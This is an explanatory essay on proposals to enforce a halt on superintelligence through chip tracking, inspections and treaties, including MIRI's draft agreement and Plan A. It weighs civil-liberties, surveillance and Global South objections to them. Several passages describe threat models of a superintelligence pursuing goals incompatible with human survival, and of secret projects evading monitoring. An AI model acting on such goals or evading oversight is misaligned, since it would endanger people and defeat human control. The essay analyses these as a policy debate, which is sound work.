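# Civil-liberties and Global South objections to security-enforced halts on superintelligence

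## Halting superintelligence and the idea of securitization

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several AI safety groups want governments to stop anyone from building it, at least for now. Some have also worked out how states could enforce a halt by tracking AI chips, inspecting the data centers that house them, controlling exports and building a treaty around the United States and China. An enforced halt is a ban or long pause that governments back with monitoring and penalties. Critics, some of whom take the dangers of AI seriously, object that enforcement would expand state surveillance and keep computing power under the control of those who have it now, and that most of the world would have no part in the decision.

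Understanding the dispute requires some knowledge of how companies make AI models and of securitization, a theory from international relations about what happens when people in power treat an issue as a matter of survival.

### Compute, and why chips are the point of control

To train a modern AI model, a company runs a program that processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Training uses more compute than any other stage of development, but inference can also occupy thousands of chips, because a company may run many copies of one model at once. The number of chips in a building is therefore not enough to tell whether they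 are being used for training or inference.

Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A FLOP threshold is a total, such as 10^24, at which legal rules begin to apply. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that analysts use as a unit of capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need about thirty years to reach 10^24. A thousand would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at full speed throughout.

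Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by counting, locating, restricting or inspecting AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard account of why it might work. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips have to be manufactured and shipped. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply them, and regulators can count them and measure what they do. Finally, a handful of firms dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government with influence over those firms can influence everyone who depends on their products.

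The tools that Sastry and colleagues discuss vary considerably in how coercive they are. Some only help officials monitor AI development, such as an international registry of AI chips or a duty on cloud providers to report large training runs. Others redirect compute toward particular countries or uses. The strongest would enforce limits directly, through physical caps on how many chips can be networked together, remote controls built into the hardware, or a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run starts. The nineteen co-authors, who included OpenAI staff and academics, disagreed about which of these would be desirable.

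They also anticipated much of what critics now argue, listing threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the centralization of power among the risks. Their main safeguard is to govern only industrial-scale computing, which protects ordinary users as long as dangerous AI requires an industrial quantity of chips. But they also identify algorithmic progress as a weakness of the whole approach, because better training methods produce the same capability with fewer chips. A regulator would then have to lower the threshold or accept covering fewer of the dangerous systems.

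### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The present campaign began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Their longer-term proposals included tracking large pools of computing power. They did not say how anyone would check that a laboratory had really stopped, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, has remained the hard part.

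Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who had been warning about the subject for some twenty years, replied within days in a Time magazine essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries. To enforce it, states would track all sales of GPUs, the graphics processors used as AI chips. They would also cap the compute that anyone could use for training and lower the cap each year as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to bomb the cluster, even at some risk of nuclear war.

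Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the AI safety community argues in public, disagreed about that last provision. One objected that it went well beyond enforcing a treaty, since it would apply to countries that had never signed. Another replied that a country openly flouting the Biological Weapons Convention could also expect retaliation, even if it had never joined. A forum thread is weak evidence of what governments think, but readers were already asking in the first weeks what a halt would mean for countries that had not agreed to it.

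In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no policy proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

The demand for a halt aimed at superintelligence in particular came on 22 October 2025. News reports such as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the odd assortment of names, which put the Duke and Duchess of Sussex beside the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines its subject as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive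 tasks". The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it and set two conditions for lifting the ban:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The text names no means of enforcement. It proposes no inspectorate or penalties and does not mention chips. It also does not specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, or which public would have to agree. The institute published a poll alongside it that surveyed only American adults. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while a further 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable.

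The omission of any enforcement drew the sharpest criticism. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that any real version of the ban would require a global organization with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse than the danger. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they share a goal before anyone designs the means. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labor before they had a legal definition of "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to carry out. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who signed the statement and collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, conceded this but doubted that it mattered.

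The strength of these objections depends on how a halt would be enforced. Inspectors can enforce a ban on child labour in factories, for example, without a worldwide register of machine tools. If a halt can work only through something like the apparatus Ball described, people who sign the statement accept more than it states. If lighter means would do, Ball's objection loses most of its force. Some signatories plainly had lighter means in mind. In a comment that Hardin (2026) reproduced for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

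Supporters of a halt also raise civil-liberties concerns. The preamble to the 2025 statement lists losses of freedom and civil liberties among the dangers of superintelligence itself. American civic groups such as Common Cause and Public Citizen back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do labor and religious bodies. Its text, reprinted on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions for lifting the ban and has a separate heading on avoiding concentrated power.

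Governments have taken up the subject but have not adopted a halt. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders, including the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". They did not ask for a halt, and they wanted oversight to grow without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute by demanding that every country halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Six governments and a group of AI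 companies then committed to a common framework for evaluation and risk management in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

### Securitization

On 23 September 2026, also at the United Nations, Amodei warned that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In international relations, securitization theory examines what can follow from such a claim. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) reduces their definition to three elements: a perceived threat to survival, a sense of urgency, and a readiness to set aside established political or social rules to meet the threat.

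In securitization theory, the speaker who presents an issue as a threat is the securitizing actor, and whatever the speaker claims to protect is the referent object. The audience may accept or reject the claim, so an attempt at securitization can fail.

Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats saying "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, like making a promise or naming a ship. By saying it, a state's representative moves an issue into a special category and claims "a special right" to use whatever means are necessary. Because the state and its elites decide when that right applies, they can use it to take control of an issue for their own purposes, and Wæver did not think anyone could easily prevent this. Securitization theory therefore gives reason for some caution about turning more and more problems into security problems, even serious ones such as environmental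 damage.

A government can securitize an invasion that is actually coming or one it has made up, and the three elements look the same in both cases. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells state that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of the threat was persuasive. Calling the campaign for a halt securitization therefore does not show that superintelligence is safe. Even if it is dangerous, emergency powers may not be the right response, and officials may not give them up afterwards.

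AI fits the theory awkwardly because speakers disagree about whose survival is at stake. In Wæver's original account, security refers to the state. Later work added macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is something larger, such as humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and found both kinds of referent object. Scientific statements mostly referred to humanity. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, wrote about a rival, and its 2019 report mentions China 696 times. This sample can show how American institutions talk about AI, but not what they would do in an emergency or how people in Nairobi or Brasília would receive the same language. The distinction between protecting a state and protecting humanity is still useful, because a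 halt presented as protection for humanity would depend on the cooperation of states that also regard AI as a weapon against each other.

The same study argues that a duty to report large training runs belongs to normal politics, much like the rules that already apply to drug makers and airlines. A system in which a government or international agency registered, monitored and controlled every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Calls for a halt fall at different points between the two. The one-sentence warning of May 2023 claims a threat to survival but proposes no measures. Yudkowsky's essay has all three elements of securitization and includes air raids as a means of enforcement. The 2025 statement has the threat and the prohibition, but it doesn't specify the enforcement, which would determine whether anyone had to set normal rules aside.

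### Who objects

Several groups have objected to an enforced halt. Civil libertarians expect that powers to monitor AI development would extend to ordinary users and researchers and would outlast the emergency. Digital-rights organizations, which defend privacy, free expression and due process in technology policy, focus on specific measures such as identity checks on cloud customers and licenses for developers. Decolonial scholars see the control of computing power as a continuation of colonial arrangements, and governments in the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia) ask who would write the rules. AI-ethics critics, who are concerned with present harms and corporate power, want strong regulation without a security apparatus.

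Civil libertarians, Global South governments and AI-ethics critics share a distrust of whoever would hold the power to enforce a halt, whether that is an intelligence agency, the United States or the largest AI companies. But they disagree about AI itself. Many governments in the Global South want more of it, and sooner, while many AI-ethics critics would prefer that nobody build general AI at all. A treaty that gave Kenya computing power in return for accepting inspections might satisfy its government, but it would not address a civil libertarian's complaint, and an AI-ethics critic might well count the extra data centers as a further harm.

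## The case for a halt backed by chip controls and inspections

The October 2025 statement left open how to enforce a prohibition. The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a detailed enforcement plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, under which the same two countries would slow and supervise work on superintelligence. The plans differ on some basic matters, including whether governments should restrict AI research or make all of it public, but they start from much the same argument.

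### Why advocates want every country inside

Training a model produces billions of parameters. Nobody can yet use them to predict what the model will do in a new situation, or adjust them to give it a chosen goal. From this, Scher and colleagues infer that a superintelligence built by current methods could well pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that humanity would not get a second attempt.

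They do not try to prove this in full. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They base the 10% figure on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, and all of them were guessing about something without precedent. A reader who puts the risk at one in ten thousand will find the rest of the proposal disproportionate.

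If a superintelligence built anywhere endangers people everywhere, a halt fails as soon as one capable country stays out of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but let others continue, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. Advocates give a similar answer to the readers who asked in 2023 what right anyone had to enforce a treaty on countries that never signed it. They argue that no country should be exempt, because none can opt out of the danger.

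Rivals would also have to believe that the halt was real. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips, so each would need to be able to check the other's declarations. Scher and colleagues think an agreement without inspections would probably collapse, and they therefore do not treat inspection as something negotiators could trade away. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest case on similar grounds, arguing that verification could widen the range of safety commitments the two countries are willing to make.

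### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors monitor those runs. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would have prohibited both training runs. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and the mistake of setting the limit too high might be irreversible.

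A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes what approval would involve. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A government would report each such run in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, include all the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within thirty days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. It could also order a pause if a model began to show worrying capabilities.

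These limits are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft therefore prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. The owner of the largest permitted private cluster could thus pass the lower threshold of 10^22 operations unnoticed in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for a banned model.

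The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The treaty text gives each government 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any such facility within twelve hours of landing at an international airport. Inspectors would have continuous physical access, at least at first, and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

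Some monitoring would extend to purchases of fewer than 16 chips. The treaty text calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips generally, because small purchases could otherwise add up to a large cluster unnoticed. A university department that bought eight chips could use them as it liked, within the training limits, but the purchase would probably be recorded.

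Algorithmic progress, the weakness that Sastry and colleagues had identified, would make even complete control of large clusters less effective. Historically, the computation needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and the private cluster of 16 chips could train it in a week. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement about sevenfold.

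Scher and colleagues propose restricting AI research so that efficiency stops improving. The alternative is for governments to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers, which they doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable in any case. Restricting research is probably the draft's most consequential choice for civil liberties, because governments would closely watch a small number of people instead of the general public. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would interview these people, run whistleblower programs and gather intelligence on their activities. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

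Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want narrow restrictions, with exemptions for applications such as self-driving cars, and they cite controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons designers mostly work in government laboratories under security clearance, whereas machine-learning researchers publish openly from universities and companies in dozens of countries.

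An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power lies and that a small group can change the rules quickly. Other states with significant power, or with leverage over AI development, might join later.

The treaty text on the book's website instead gives every member state one vote in a general conference, which elects ten of the council's fifteen members with regard to geography. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats but have no veto. A simple majority can approve a surprise inspection. In an emergency, the head of the agency can change the thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research for thirty days before the council has to agree. Brazil or Kenya would have some say under this arrangement, whereas the two-member council would give them none,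 at least at first. Both versions come from MIRI's circle, so the case for a halt does not seem to require that two countries run it.

Inspections are meant to catch members that cheat in secret. If a country openly defied the rules, the coalition would cut off its AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then impose sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could disrupt the work in other ways, which Scher and colleagues do not specify. The treaty text is more explicit about non-members, allowing only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Its commentary compares a superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange and says it "must be treated accordingly". A government that declined to join would lose large-scale AI computing for every purpose, including harmless ones. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to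 join willingly once they understand the danger, with security and access to AI infrastructure as further inducements, but a country facing that loss would have little choice.

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The 2025 statement also required strong public buy-in, which Scher and colleagues do not list. They leave it to world leaders to add conditions on matters such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

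Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think a race would create more such openings. It would also leave existing chips in place, so a country that decided to break out could move fast. Dismantling the chips and the factories might extend the time a breakout takes to a decade or more, but they judged that governments would be less likely to accept this.

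They believed the measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them in late 2025. But if, before the halt, a company trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive. An enforced halt therefore becomes more intrusive the longer governments wait, and someone who finds the present draft barely tolerable may have good reason to reject a later one.

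### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach an agreement and mostly keep it. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their four co-authors recommend Plan A without predicting that governments will adopt it, but the later events are their predictions of what would follow if governments did. They wrote a story because they think most policy proposals turn out to be unworkable or to have unpleasant side effects when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

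In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029. They let companies keep building more capable models under a shared ceiling until 2035, when development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence follows in 2040. Plan A is thus a managed slowdown that includes an enforced halt of about five years.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Arms control agreements tend not to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. During a halt, hidden projects make progress, and better chips and methods eventually put dangerous training within reach of an ordinary university. Waiting also prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that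 advanced AI might help reduce. A fifty-year halt could therefore end with the race restarting in worse conditions. MIRI would reply that five years may not be enough to learn how to control a superintelligence, and that leaders can shorten a long halt more easily than they can extend a short one.

The chip controls go further than those in MIRI's draft. The firms that dominate chip design and production are all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of them, so the two governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers. Auditors would check that they complied. Investigators would trace existing chips through sellers' records and the electricity use of large data centers. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed data centers, which the plan calls whitesites, where each side could inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment is not ready,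 and Alexander thought it would take a year or two to develop. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concluded in December that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would account for 98.5% of existing chips. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet tried such a search. The percentage can also be misleading because the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, as Scher and colleagues point out in defending their own search for old chips. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents, for example, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000. Gathered in one place and running at full speed, they could perform 10^24 operations in about two hours.

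MIRI's draft would count that as a disaster. The AI Futures Project accepts the possibility for a limited period because it calculates that a secret project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show how a pause can shorten such timetables. Compute continues to grow while the frontier stands still, so a project that cheats during the pause needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than it would have earlier, even though it has just as much ground to make up. Whether Plan A's five-year pause is short enough depends on how fast this catch-up time shrinks.

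The plan relies on a threat that the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each of the two powers keeps its newest computers on territory that the other can reach, so a government that broke the agreement would expect to lose the machines it needed to benefit from breaking it. Neither power has to trust an international agency to act.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research from MIRI's. It would make all AI research public, so that governments and outsiders could see how companies build their systems and dozens of firms could catch up with the leaders. The parameters of the most capable models would not be public. Alexander describes data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards who search visitors for USB drives. Companies could not make these models open-weight, which would let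 anyone download the parameters and run them on their own machines, but people everywhere could use the models through the licensed data centers.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought Plan A's openness about research was a serious error, because somebody might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to punish researchers who shared new techniques. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would probably damage public judgment about the risks of AI and that restricting speech is generally bad for the usual reasons, but did not rule them out if there were enough political support. The same author called a longer shutdown, which the scenario includes as "Plan S", a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

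Later in the story, monitoring also spreads beyond data centers. By the mid-2030s, AI systems are speeding up industry so much that governments worry about new weapons and about one country outgrowing another. They confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all parties inspect heavily.

Under the plan, Washington and Beijing raise the ceiling on capabilities together. Other countries join later as what Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they receive data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Compensating states for accepting limits in this way is called benefit-sharing. Alexander regards it as a nice gesture that the plan does not strictly need, because in his view no other country could do much with AI alone. He was giving his own opinion and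 not the group's, but he stated very plainly where a government in Africa or Latin America would stand.

The plan is also rather vague about how the two leading powers would make decisions together. A reviewer argued in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that it explains at length how governments would see all use of compute but contains no actual decision procedures. The project's own researchers write in *Additional research for Plan A* that they are especially uncertain about how the United States would govern itself during such a period. Privacy advocates object to how much governments would see, and the plan does not yet settle who inside those governments would control the information.

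The group has since proposed a much smaller first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to research, safety work and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly any slowdown short of switching the chips off would need this information. The companies may be open to the general idea. Tim Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all said they would support having the option of a global slowdown or pause, though admitting foreign inspectors would be a much bigger step.

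### Caps, campaigns and sabotage

Aguirre had proposed looser limits in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and wants companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Governments would cap training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the speed of running a model at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. Developers of the riskiest systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. This would leave part of the enforcement to existing courts and insurers, which most civil libertarians would rather deal with than intelligence agencies.

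ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, focuses on persuading legislators. By December 2025 more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and its 2026 campaign still seeks a prohibition on superintelligence. Winning over elected politicians gives a halt some democratic support before anyone negotiates a treaty. That support is won country by country, however, and British legislators cannot consent on behalf of people in countries such as Nigeria.

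In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that major powers would hold back even without an agreement. If a rival approached a dominant form of AI, they expect a major power to sabotage its project, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as strikes on data centers. Every government can foresee this, so each has a reason for restraint. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would also impose strict controls to keep AI chips and model parameters away from terrorists and rogue states, while the United States continued to compete. This is not strictly an enforced halt, because nobody bans anything, but it relies on some of the same means as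 proposals for an enforced halt, above all tracking chips and threatening to destroy data centers.

### Who is watched, who decides and who is coerced

| Proposal | Who is watched | Who decides | Who is coerced, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, developers training above 10^22 FLOP, and researchers with frontier skills | The United States and China at first; in the treaty version, a fifteen-member council | Holdouts and violators, through export controls, sanctions and disruption |
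| Plan A | Chipmakers, licensed data centers, AI developers and, later, special economic zones | The United States and China, with other states as observers | The two powers, through threats to each other's compute; unlicensed buyers, through refusal of chips |
| Aguirre's caps | Operators of very large computing clusters | National regulators and courts, and later the parties to an international agreement | Developers, through caps and liability |
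| ControlAI's campaign | Developers of the most powerful systems | National legislatures, then treaty negotiators | Companies, through binding law |
| Deterrence | Rival governments' AI projects | Each major power for itself | Any state that nears dominance, through sabotage |

MIRI's draft poses the greatest risk to individuals because it is the only proposal that subjects a researcher's own work and conversations to international inspection. Plan A calls for much more information about machines and industry but lets people publish what they discover. Deterrence doesn't require inspectors in laboratories, but it would depend heavily on espionage, which is subject to fewer legal checks than treaty inspections.

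Smaller states would at least vote under MIRI's treaty text, whereas deterrence leaves them with no formal role, because only a country with capable cyber forces or missiles can take part. Deterrence could still harm them, since a third country might regard a foreign company's data center on their territory as a target. Plan A's promise to put data centers in observer states carries a similar risk, at least if those centers hold chips that Washington or Beijing would want to destroy after the agreement failed.

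## The civil-liberties case against monitoring AI use and research

Civil libertarians argue that a halt on superintelligence could affect the liberties of most people, even though most will never own sixteen H100s or train a model. They say inspectors looking for forbidden work may have to look at what people ask AI systems to do, and governments may have to restrict what researchers study and publish. People could also lose the option of running a capable model on a machine that nobody else can see.

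### Reading what people ask

A ban on training does not by itself require anyone to read conversations, but a capable model can do AI research. Someone with a secret project could rent an approved model, ask it to design better training methods and use the answers on hidden chips. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that this would be very hard to do undetected because governments would be monitoring inference.

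*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, contains the most detailed privacy objection to this arrangement. Governments could read AI traffic as plain text through optical taps, which copy the signal passing along a fiber-optic cable. The reviewer concludes that surveillance of almost anything done with AI would become technically trivial. Because the AI Futures Project expects nearly the whole economy to depend on AI by then, the reviewer compares the taps to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

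Plan A offers some privacy through zero data retention, a policy under which a provider does not store what users ask or what the model answers. According to the reviewer, the plan caps the computing power available to consumers under this policy at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which gives partial protection, and 100 billion with none. If all three caps were reached, about a millionth of this computing power would have full protection, and about a thousandth would have full or partial protection.

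Those fractions measure chips rather than people. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, or about three-quarters of a word. Even at a tenth of full speed, 100,000 H100s could produce about 50 million tokens a second, or about 3,000 words a day for each of a billion people. The smallest cap might therefore cover much ordinary conversation, but it would cover very little of the long, expensive work that a business, a newspaper or a political campaign might give to the best models. The reviewer says that only comparatively weak models would qualify for full protection anyway. The largest cap also applies to a much bigger industry than today's. Plan A's limit for the whole United States in 2032, which a more sympathetic reviewer quotes in *Plan A by AI 2040*, is 5 billion H100-equivalents.

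The more serious complaint is that neither power has a reason to enforce the privacy rules against the other. Each would punish the other for hiding chips, because hidden chips threaten it directly. But Beijing would lose nothing if Washington started reading Americans' conversations, so the threat to destroy data centers would not protect anyone's privacy. The reviewer calls zero retention a "completely detachable part of the plan" and expects governments to drop it. A commenter under the review asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could have Plan A without the privacy rules.

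Daniel Kokotajlo replied that governments could turn authoritarian under the other plans too. He thought surveillance would probably be worse if the race continued, because there would be fewer leading companies in fewer countries and the public would know less about how they trained their models. He also said that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of inference under zero retention. This is a substantial concession, since it suggests the deal does not depend on the low caps on zero retention. But it doesn't provide a way to enforce higher caps, and inspectors cannot look for hidden research in conversations exempt from monitoring.

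Scott Alexander thinks critics are defending privacy that people have already lost. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he cites a mass shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, and the company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. Canada's AI minister later summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when they should report users. Alexander argues that companies already monitor conversations, and that Plan A at least calls for zero retention in consumer AI.

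One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong review made a similar point about the law, asking whether the US government couldn't already access conversations on commercial servers. Another answered that it can compel a company to hand over records when it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. To get more than that, an official has to lie to the company about the reason. Alexander is right that privacy is already weak, but a direct tap would bypass the company and so remove one of the few remaining checks, the chance that someone outside the government notices an improper demand and contests it in court.

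Courts can also demand stored conversations for reasons unrelated to security. In 2025, a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve data that customers presumed it had deleted. Jalan's *Private Inference vs Cloud AI* uses the order to show how legal obligations can override a provider's normal practice. Zero retention protects people from such orders because the provider has no stored conversations to preserve.

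Even commercial privacy promises have exceptions. OpenAI promises eligible business customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. It still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires companies to report them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI* (2026). OpenAI also warns that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while its existing checks for these customers examine one at a time. It is developing a system to examine interactions together while keeping its promise. Providers therefore have their own reasons to examine more of what people do, whether or not there is a treaty.

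### Function creep

Civil libertarians also doubt that governments would keep using such monitoring only to prevent superintelligence. Using a monitoring power for purposes other than the one that justified it is called function creep.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in response to the attacks of September 2001. The act gave federal agents a general authority for delayed-notice searches, in which they can enter a home or office under a warrant and tell the owner only afterwards. In the 2013 fiscal year, federal judges received about 11,000 requests connected with such searches. Around half of one percent concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. This was legal because Congress had not limited the power to terrorism cases, even though terrorism was the argument for passing it.

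Alexander accepts that enforcement can do harm far beyond the thing a government wants to regulate. The ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. But he thinks AI chips are more like Xanax or Adderall, legal medicines that the United States regulates as controlled substances. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and secure their stock, and most people who have nothing to do with these medicines never notice. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th for regulatory burden.

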